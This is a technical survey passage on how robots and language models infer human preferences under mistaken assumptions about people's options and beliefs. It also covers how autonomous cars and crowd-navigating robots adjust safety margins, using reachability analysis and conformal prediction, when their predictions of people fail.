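An observer that correctly models how someone chooses can also infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options they had. An unmodelled obstacle can cause this error. A robot that doesn't know about the coffee spill assumes that the straight path was open, and concludes that the person likes walking along the wall.

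*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, but they never noticed it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

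Suppose the robot uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and considers two equally likely hypotheses, that the shopper values the flashy packet 2 units more than the plain one or 2 units less. One purchase of the flashy packet raises the probability that the shopper prefers flashy packets to 0.88, and three raise it to above 0.99. But the purchases are not evidence of either preference, because a shopper who sees only the flashy packet buys it under both hypotheses.

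If someone picks an option that the robot's model rules out, the robot can detect that the model is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied cases without this warning. In simulated grid worlds with lava, they varied which routes the person could demonstrate and which routes the robot's model treated as available to the person. Regret is how much less reward the robot earns than one given the person's real options, so negative regret means that the wrong assumption helped.

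| Was the best route open to the person? | Routes the robot assumed were open | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and some extra | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.059 |

When the best route was open to the person, the robot tended to be underconfident if it assumed extra routes and overconfident if it missed real ones. Neither error changed the average regret much. Swapping the real and assumed routes turns one error into the other and exactly reverses its effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely and the person would pick the same route in each.

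The high figure in the last row comes from a few extreme cases among 24 runs, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In an example of this kind, the person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route and believes that shorter routes with less lava were available. The person's choice is therefore the worst of the routes the robot considers, and the robot infers that they like long routes through lava.

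Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a longer list makes this reversal less likely. Adding options would not help the peanut shopper, because the robot's error there is including an option it should have left out. With walkers, a robot should therefore allow for routes that seem odd, and also for the chance that the obvious route was unavailable.

### False beliefs that look like poor choices

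People also act on mistaken ideas about what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) treat a clumsy user as someone whose actions would work well if the world behaved as the user believes it does. For example, a driver who skids on ice may have steered correctly for a dry road. An observer who assumes the driver knew about the ice has to attribute the skid to random error or a wish to leave the road.

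Reddy and colleagues first observe the person performing tasks whose goals are known and find the dynamics under which those actions would have been nearly optimal. They then use these believed dynamics to infer the person's intent in new tasks. One known task isn't enough, because any behaviour would look optimal if the person believed that every action led to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this explanation out. They can also assume that the person expects each action to have the real effect of some available action, as when someone confuses two buttons.

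In a simulated grid world, standard reward inference failed to learn what people with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics wanted, but it succeeded once it used the dynamics they believed in. A method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This is expected because a strange action can always come from either a strange goal or a strange belief, and tasks with known goals provide the information needed to tell which.

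Twelve people then played Lunar Lander. The dynamics of a slower game best explained their actions. The assistance software inferred where each player expected an action to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this assistance, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

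The study doesn't establish that the players held false beliefs. They may have understood the game but been too slow for it, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version. The assistance works either way. But a player who was merely slow would play differently with more time to think, and a prediction that attributed the errors to false beliefs would miss this change.

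### Language models and human rationality

A language model has no explicit β, but its predictions of what people will do imply some level of rationality. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured this level by comparing predictions from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus with a large collection of real human decisions. The predictions were closer to expected value theory than to what people chose. The theory assumes that people multiply each payoff by its probability and pick the option with the larger total. Given a choice between 3 dollars for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4 dollars, someone who follows the theory takes the gamble because it is worth 3.20 dollars on average, but many people would take the certain 3 dollars.

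When the same models did the reverse task, inferring preferences from other people's choices, their answers closely matched those of human observers. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that people also expect others to be rational when they interpret behaviour. Agreement with human observers is therefore a poor test of whether a model has inferred the chooser's preferences correctly, because both can make the same mistake if the chooser was short-sighted or missed the cheaper packet.

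The models in that study date from 2024, and later work has mostly measured the choices language models make for themselves instead. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also separates reasoning models from conversational ones, and suggests that training on mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. In a working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models were more human-like in tasks about preferences but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

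A model that chooses rationally can still predict accurately that people won't, just as an economist can. Reasoning models therefore don't necessarily overestimate human rationality even more. Only a test of the newer models' predictions against real choices, like the one in 2024, would settle whether they do.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests an inference about people, though on the older GPT-4o. The model learned that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency, Tenits, over 26 of another, Tanas. The larger amount is enough to explain that choice, but in every query the model attributed it to a liking for Tenits. The language models in the study then favoured that currency in their own choices, almost as strongly as when people actually preferred it.

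## Cars and crowds: changing the safety margin while predictions fail

A robot can keep further away from someone who is behaving unexpectedly without working out why. Several systems for traffic and crowds track how well recent predictions have matched people's movements and adjust the robot's safety margin accordingly. They differ in how quickly they widen the margin and in what they fall back on when the predictions fail completely.

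### Returning to the worst case on the road

The full reachable set covers everywhere another car could go, but doesn't account for the robot car's ability to get out of the way. A backward reachable set does account for it, since it consists of all arrangements of the two cars from which the other driver could force a collision within a given time, however well the robot brakes and steers. A safety monitor can let the robot's planner drive while the cars are outside this set, and take control when they reach its boundary.

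The calculation treats the two drivers as opponents:

max over u_R, min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the joint state of the cars, f is its rate of change, and V is zero or negative in the unsafe set. The robot chooses its control u_R to raise V, and the calculation assumes that the other driver chooses u_H to lower it.

The size of the unsafe set depends heavily on which controls the other driver may use. Suppose the robot follows another car, both travel at 15 metres per second, and the robot can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the car in front can brake at 8, any gap below 5.9 metres is unsafe over a two-second horizon. If the car in front never brakes harder than 6, a gap of 2 metres is enough.

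One monitor for self-driving cars narrows these limits while the other driver fits a model, and restores them when the driver does not. The model treats driving as a game in which one driver leads and the other adapts. The monitor repeats four steps:

1. It generates candidate manoeuvres for the next two seconds and scores each by how well it would serve the other driver, who wants to make progress, drive smoothly and avoid a crash.
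2. From recent driving, it updates a joint belief about whether the driver is leading or following and about β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.
3. It averages each manoeuvre's probability over that belief and discards manoeuvres below 0.001.
4. It takes the most extreme controls in the remaining manoeuvres as the driver's limits and looks up the matching unsafe set, computed in advance.

When β is low, all manoeuvres are about equally likely, so they should all pass the threshold, and the monitor should again allow for the worst case. This works only if the threshold is below one divided by the number of candidate manoeuvres. With 500 candidates, each has a probability of about 0.002 at low β, so a manoeuvre that is plausible only at low β passes a threshold of 0.001 once the probability assigned to that β exceeds one half. With 2,000 candidates, each has a probability of about 0.0005, and the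 monitor would discard them all just when the most caution is needed.

The designers simulated 20 interactions for each kind of driver in two settings. The distracted driver ignored the game and held the controls constant. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which the monitor overrode the robot's planner.

| Other driver | Roundabout, full unsafe set | Roundabout, adjusted set | Highway, full unsafe set | Highway, adjusted set |
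|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Fits it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither version had a collision. With drivers who fitted the model, the adjusted set improved the robot's reward by 28 percent at the roundabout and 24 percent on the highway. With distracted drivers, the reward barely improved, as expected if the monitor had returned to the worst case. Twenty interactions without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent.

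Two further roundabout tests each changed one part of the method. When the monitor always relied on the game model, the robot collided with distracted drivers in 25 percent of interactions, because the monitor's limits excluded what those drivers were doing. When the monitor kept the β update but used a model in which drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but it took control in 24.7 percent of time steps, even around drivers who fitted the game model. Confidence in this simpler model was always low, so the monitor almost always assumed the worst case. Adjusting confidence can therefore keep the robot safe when the model is poor, but the robot gains efficiency only if the model is good.

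The designers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, treating one car in each as the robot. The adjusted set was much smaller than the full one, and the recorded cars entered it less often. But human drivers entered even the smallest set the method could produce, which is calculated by allowing the other driver only the range of controls they went on to use. This is partly because the monitor treats the other driver as an opponent who might use the most extreme of those controls at the worst moment.

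### Learning another car's limits as it drives

A car can also learn another driver's limits without modelling what the driver wants. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) draw an ellipse around the accelerations a driver has used so far. They assume the driver's future accelerations will stay inside it and compute every position the driver's car could reach. When a new acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the planner switches to the smallest ellipse that contains both the old one and the new acceleration.

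In the simulations, the ellipse starts from deliberately low accelerations of 0.2 metres per second squared along the road and 0.1 across it. Over the four-second forecast, a sideways acceleration of 0.1 moves a car 0.8 metres, too little to change lanes. If the driver then accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second squared, the forecast reaches 8 metres to the side once it next updates.

One observation is enough to trigger this change, whereas a belief about β may need several before it shifts. But the ellipse never shrinks, so a driver who swerves once will look capable of another swerve until the encounter ends.

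The robot plans two paths that share their first 0.4 seconds. The first is based on the most likely forecast and aims for speed and comfort, while the second avoids anywhere the other cars could reach. The robot can therefore drive efficiently as long as it keeps a safe way out.

Yang and colleagues tested the planner on a recorded highway scene in which a driver changes lane, pauses and then abruptly cuts across again. They ran the test three times from each of 11 starting distances.

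| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest gap | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths, point forecast only | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| One path, constant-velocity forecast | 18% | 0.35 m | 20.2 m/s |
| Two paths, learned limits | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |
| One path, learned limits | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Two paths, fixed limits of 3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |

With learned limits and two paths, the car was nearly as fast as the planners that crashed, and the last two rows suggest that it needed both. With learned limits and one path, it was slower than with fixed limits and two paths, because a single path has to be safe against every possible manoeuvre for the whole four seconds. The one-path planners also use different optimisation software, so the comparison isn't exact.

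A wide ellipse, like a low β, doesn't show what caused the surprise. When Yang and colleagues added sensor noise with occasional very large errors, the car kept a gap of 2.38 metres but slowed to 14.6 metres per second. That is slower than the planner with fixed limits drove under ordinary noise, although the other driver was no more erratic than before.

They also tested the method on two one-tenth-scale cars. When the other car cut in erratically, its ellipse grew quickly and the robot left more room when overtaking. When the other car drifted across steadily, the ellipse stayed smaller and the robot passed closer.

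The safety proof holds only while other drivers stay within their learned limits. Yang and colleagues rely on the updates to extend the proof to real driving, but an update happens only after a driver has exceeded the limits. In the highway scene, the car still had enough room to respond at that point.

### Five people in one room

Goal and confidence inference has to run separately for each person in a crowd, which used to be too slow for more than one or two people. On the graphics card that Lu and colleagues used, a ten-step forecast for one person takes 8 milliseconds with ten possible goals and five values of β. They report a 300-fold speed-up over a basic version on an ordinary processor, but the speed-up over compiled code on that processor is about 29-fold.

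With five people and 21 goals, the room trial produced only 11 forecasts per second, still slightly faster than the robot replanned. At that rate, a person walking at typical speed moves 13 centimetres between forecasts. Faster computing doesn't make evidence arrive sooner, though, and the camera supplied positions only 30 times a second.

The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second with the planner that searched for complete paths. A second planner, which adjusted the robot's controls 30 times a second, reached 1.1 metres per second and reacted faster when forecasts changed.

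The trial produced both of the failures that an adjustable margin is meant to prevent, excessive caution and near-misses. Forecasts could rule out much of the floor even with the planner's permissive 10 percent limit on collision risk. If a collision means that the centres of the robot and a person come within 45 centimetres of each other, the collision zone around each person is a circle of 0.64 square metres. The positions with a risk of 10 percent or more can then cover up to ten times that area, or 6.4 square metres, per person at any moment. For five people, that is up to 32 of the room's 52 square metres.

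Lu and colleagues freed some of this space by ruling out high speeds for people standing still. They gave those speeds a score of minus infinity, which makes their probability practically zero whatever the person's goal or β.

The fix assumes that someone who is standing still will not walk off quickly during the three-second forecast. If they do, they could be more than 4 metres away by the end. The robot corrects the forecast once the camera detects movement, so the assumption matters most when the robot is passing close by. A person who has paused at a shelf is quite likely to leave soon, but the robot cannot predict when from their stillness or their previous walk.

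Lu and colleagues trace the near-misses to tracking errors and model mismatch, and propose adding reachability methods such as FaSTrack to prevent more of them. FaSTrack's allowance for drift would help with errors in the robot's own movement, but it can't correct a forecast that puts the person in the wrong place. Some forecasts even passed through obstacles, because the walking model ignores them and scores each step by its distance from the goal.

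### Margins that follow recent errors

Conformal methods set the margin directly from the size of past errors, so they need no list of goals and no model of rationality. Any forecaster will do. The robot draws a circle around each predicted position and checks later whether the person was inside it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, which appeared in 2021, introduced a way to keep adjusting such sets as the data change. In a simple version, the radius q changes after every forecast the robot can check:

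q′ = q + η · (miss − α)

Miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose α is 0.1, η is 10 centimetres and the radius starts at 50 centimetres. Each miss adds 9 centimetres to the radius and each success removes 1. A walker who usually stays within 30 centimetres of the forecast turns and is now 90 centimetres from it. The next five circles miss the walker, and the radius grows to 59, 68, 77, 86 and then 95 centimetres, so the sixth circle contains the walker. After the walk becomes predictable again, the radius takes 45 successes to return to 50 centimetres.

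A larger η would speed this up, but the margin would swing much more sharply. With η at 0.5 metres, a single miss would take the radius to 95 centimetres, and every success would then remove 5 centimetres. The method also can't score a forecast until the predicted moment arrives, so if it forecasts a person's position three seconds ahead just as they turn, it has to wait three seconds to register the miss.

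### When the crowd starts moving differently

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, measured how such margins behave when a crowd changes. Their robot trained in simulation among people walking at about 1 metre per second. In one test, 11 or 12 people instead crossed its route from both sides at about 1.8 metres per second. The margins were meant to contain 90 percent of people's positions. These are the results for forecasts one step, or 0.25 seconds, ahead:

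| Time step | Coverage with circles | Coverage with ellipses | Average circle | Average ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 88% | 0.10 m² | 0.09 m² |
| 40 | 52% | 74% | 1.07 m² | 0.56 m² |
| 80 | 91% | 90% | 2.06 m² | 0.45 m² |

Coverage was close to the target at first, fell when the crowd's movement stopped matching the forecasts, and later recovered. By then the circles were about 20 times as large as at step 10. The recovery is also less certain than it looks, because the late figures for this crossing crowd may come from only 58 forecasts. All of those figures, including the ones for two-step forecasts, are exact multiples of 1/58.

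The ellipses did better because the forecasting errors were larger along one axis. If a forecaster keeps underestimating people's speed, for example, those people will be ahead of their predicted positions rather than to the side. A circle has to grow in every direction to cover that error, while an ellipse can stretch along one axis. Li and colleagues add up past errors to find the axis along which the errors are largest, stretch the margin along it and adjust the margin's overall size by the conformal rule.

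The ellipse is more informative than a single confidence value, but it doesn't show which side of the forecast the errors fall on. It stays centred on the forecast, and squaring the errors makes one to the left count the same as one to the right. If a person heading for an unlisted door is always 60 centimetres to the left of the forecast, the margin will also stretch to the right, where they have never been.

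With elliptical safety margins, the robot collided in 21.4 percent of 1,250 trials with the crossing crowd, compared with 25.5 percent with circular margins. It collided in only 2.2 percent of trials with the kind of crowd it had trained on, so most of the risk added by the unfamiliar crowd remained even with the ellipses.

Li and colleagues also capped the margins at a radius of 1 metre so that the robot could keep moving. They acknowledge that the conformal guarantee no longer applies once the cap changes a margin. This is most likely to happen after a run of misses.

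### When no path fits outside the margin

An uncapped margin can leave a robot with no permitted path. To avoid this, *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has the planner propose a path first and checks it against the margins afterwards. The planner penalises paths that come too close to people's predicted positions, but it can always produce a path. If that path fails the check, the robot tries a set of slower or turning manoeuvres, and if none of those passes, it brakes.

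Their guarantee includes the cases in which nothing passed:

share of unsafe moments ≤ δ + r_T + share with an untracked person + share with no verified action

δ is the accepted miss rate and r_T is an allowance that shrinks as the number of steps T grows. The last term matters in a dense crowd. If the robot has no verified action half the time, the formula allows it to be too close to someone more than half the time.

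The allowance r_T can shrink very slowly. With a tuning constant of 1, it is still 0.23 after 1,000 steps. A smaller constant tightens the guarantee but makes the margin change more sharply in response to a run of misses.

Crowds also enlarge the margin even when each person's forecast is no less accurate. Guo and colleagues add the squares of the forecast errors for everyone in view, take the square root, and keep the robot that far from each person, so one erratic walker widens the margin around everyone. If each forecast is off by 20 centimetres, the margin is 40 centimetres for four people and 69 for twelve.

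In simulation, the robot crossed a 10-metre square against, across or through crowds of 4, 8 and 12 people, ten times in each arrangement. In every arrangement, it reached its goal in at least 80 percent of runs and collided in at most 10 percent. An earlier conformal planner, which imposed its margins as strict limits, rarely collided but took about 102 seconds to cross against eight people, compared with 39 for the new method. Most of the earlier planner's runs ended at the time limit. A planner with no conformal margin collided in all ten runs against the same crowd.

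The earlier planner was so slow because it updated its margins by changing the target coverage rather than the radius itself. After enough misses, the target became complete coverage, which a set based only on past errors can't guarantee unless it is infinite. This is also a return to the worst case, but a more extreme one than in driving, because it allows for people who move infinitely fast. Limiting the set to the full reachable set would remove the impossible positions without losing coverage, as long as the assumed top speed was right.

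With only ten runs per arrangement, chance could have affected the results considerably. When eight people walked in all directions, the new method collided in 10 percent of runs in the main test and 20 percent in a separate comparison. It still counted as successful every time, because success meant reaching the goal in time. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot with its own camera and laser scanner, but they note that its margins don't account for errors in those sensors.

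### Calibrating the forecaster itself

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, object that adding a conformal margin to a trained forecaster leaves the forecaster itself as unreliable as before. They prefer to train the forecaster so that its uncertainty is accurate from the start. They also note that standard conformal prediction needs separate calibration data. This second objection applies less to methods that adjust the margin while the robot moves.

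Many forecasters predict a two-dimensional bell curve for each future position. If the curve is right, its ellipse at two standard deviations should contain the person 86 percent of the time. For one widely used neural network, tested on a set of recorded pedestrians, the ellipse contained them only 67 percent of the time. A planner that relied on this ellipse would underestimate the risk of passing just outside it.

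Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues changed the score used to train the network. The usual score rewards the network for giving high probability to people's actual positions, which can produce ellipses much too small or too large. The new score compares the share of people inside each ellipse with the share a correct bell curve would contain, and adds a penalty for errors in the predicted position. On the same recordings, the two-standard-deviation ellipse contained people about 78 percent of the time with the new score.

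The tests covered four forecasters on four sets of recordings, using a planner that took the predicted uncertainty into account. The new training raised the share of runs that reached the goal in 10 of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in five. In one of the larger gains, the share rose from 71 to 85 percent and collisions fell from 29 to 15 percent. These gains usually came with a longer path, because the robot detoured around ellipses that had previously been too small.

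Calibration also depended on the people in the training data. When the newest forecaster was trained and tested on the same locations, the new training reduced the average gap between actual and ideal coverage from 11 to 6 percentage points. At a location it had not trained on, the gap was 15 points even with the new training, larger than the 11 points under ordinary training at familiar locations.

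### What long-run coverage promises when someone turns

The conformal guarantee is unusual because it requires almost no assumptions about people. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes it as holding for arbitrary sequences of data. The proof for the simple rule above takes one line. Adding up all the changes in the radius gives

total misses − α · T = (final radius − starting radius) / η

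If the radius stays within fixed limits, the right-hand side can't keep growing, so the average miss rate approaches α as T increases. This holds whether people walk to listed goals or try to defeat the forecast.

The average can take a long time to settle. *SPLICE* (2026) calculates that, for the original method with an adjustment rate of 0.01, the miss rate after T forecasts can differ from its target by at most 99.8/T. After 100 forecasts, this bound rules out practically nothing. Guaranteeing a difference below one percentage point takes nearly 10,000 forecasts, or about 42 minutes at four per second. In practice the miss rate usually settles much sooner, but someone may cross the robot's path in a few seconds.

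Misses can also cluster at particular moments even when the average is correct. In the numerical example, suppose the walker turns once every 50 forecasts and stays off the predicted path for eight of them. The robot misses the first five and covers the next 45, and the radius returns to exactly 50 centimetres in time for the next turn. The robot therefore keeps its 90 percent coverage indefinitely while missing the start of every turn.

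Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. Long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any given time, or even useful prediction sets. A robot could reach 90 percent coverage by predicting that a pedestrian could be anywhere nine times out of ten, and nowhere the tenth time. Liang, Ren and Chen propose judging a method by how far its coverage probability is from the target at each step, and they design one that discards old errors when it detects a change. But the method's guarantees assume independent observations, whereas a pedestrian who is left of the forecast now will probably be left of it a moment later. This method has a delay too, because it needs evidence to detect a change.

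Another guarantee limits runs of misses, though it doesn't prevent the first one. Under the assumptions of *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025), a method with a 10 percent target covers at least nine steps after every miss. To guarantee this whatever the person does next, the margin must cover the largest possible error as soon as the first miss occurs. For a walker, that again means covering everywhere they could reach.

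A designer has to choose a minimum margin in advance to cover a person's first step aside. If the person walks at 1 metre per second, a forecast 0.25 seconds ahead can be wrong by at most half a metre, which happens when they are predicted to go straight on but turn back. A minimum margin of that size is often practical. For a forecast three seconds ahead, the largest error is 6 metres, which is more than the width of the room in which Lu and colleagues tested their robot.
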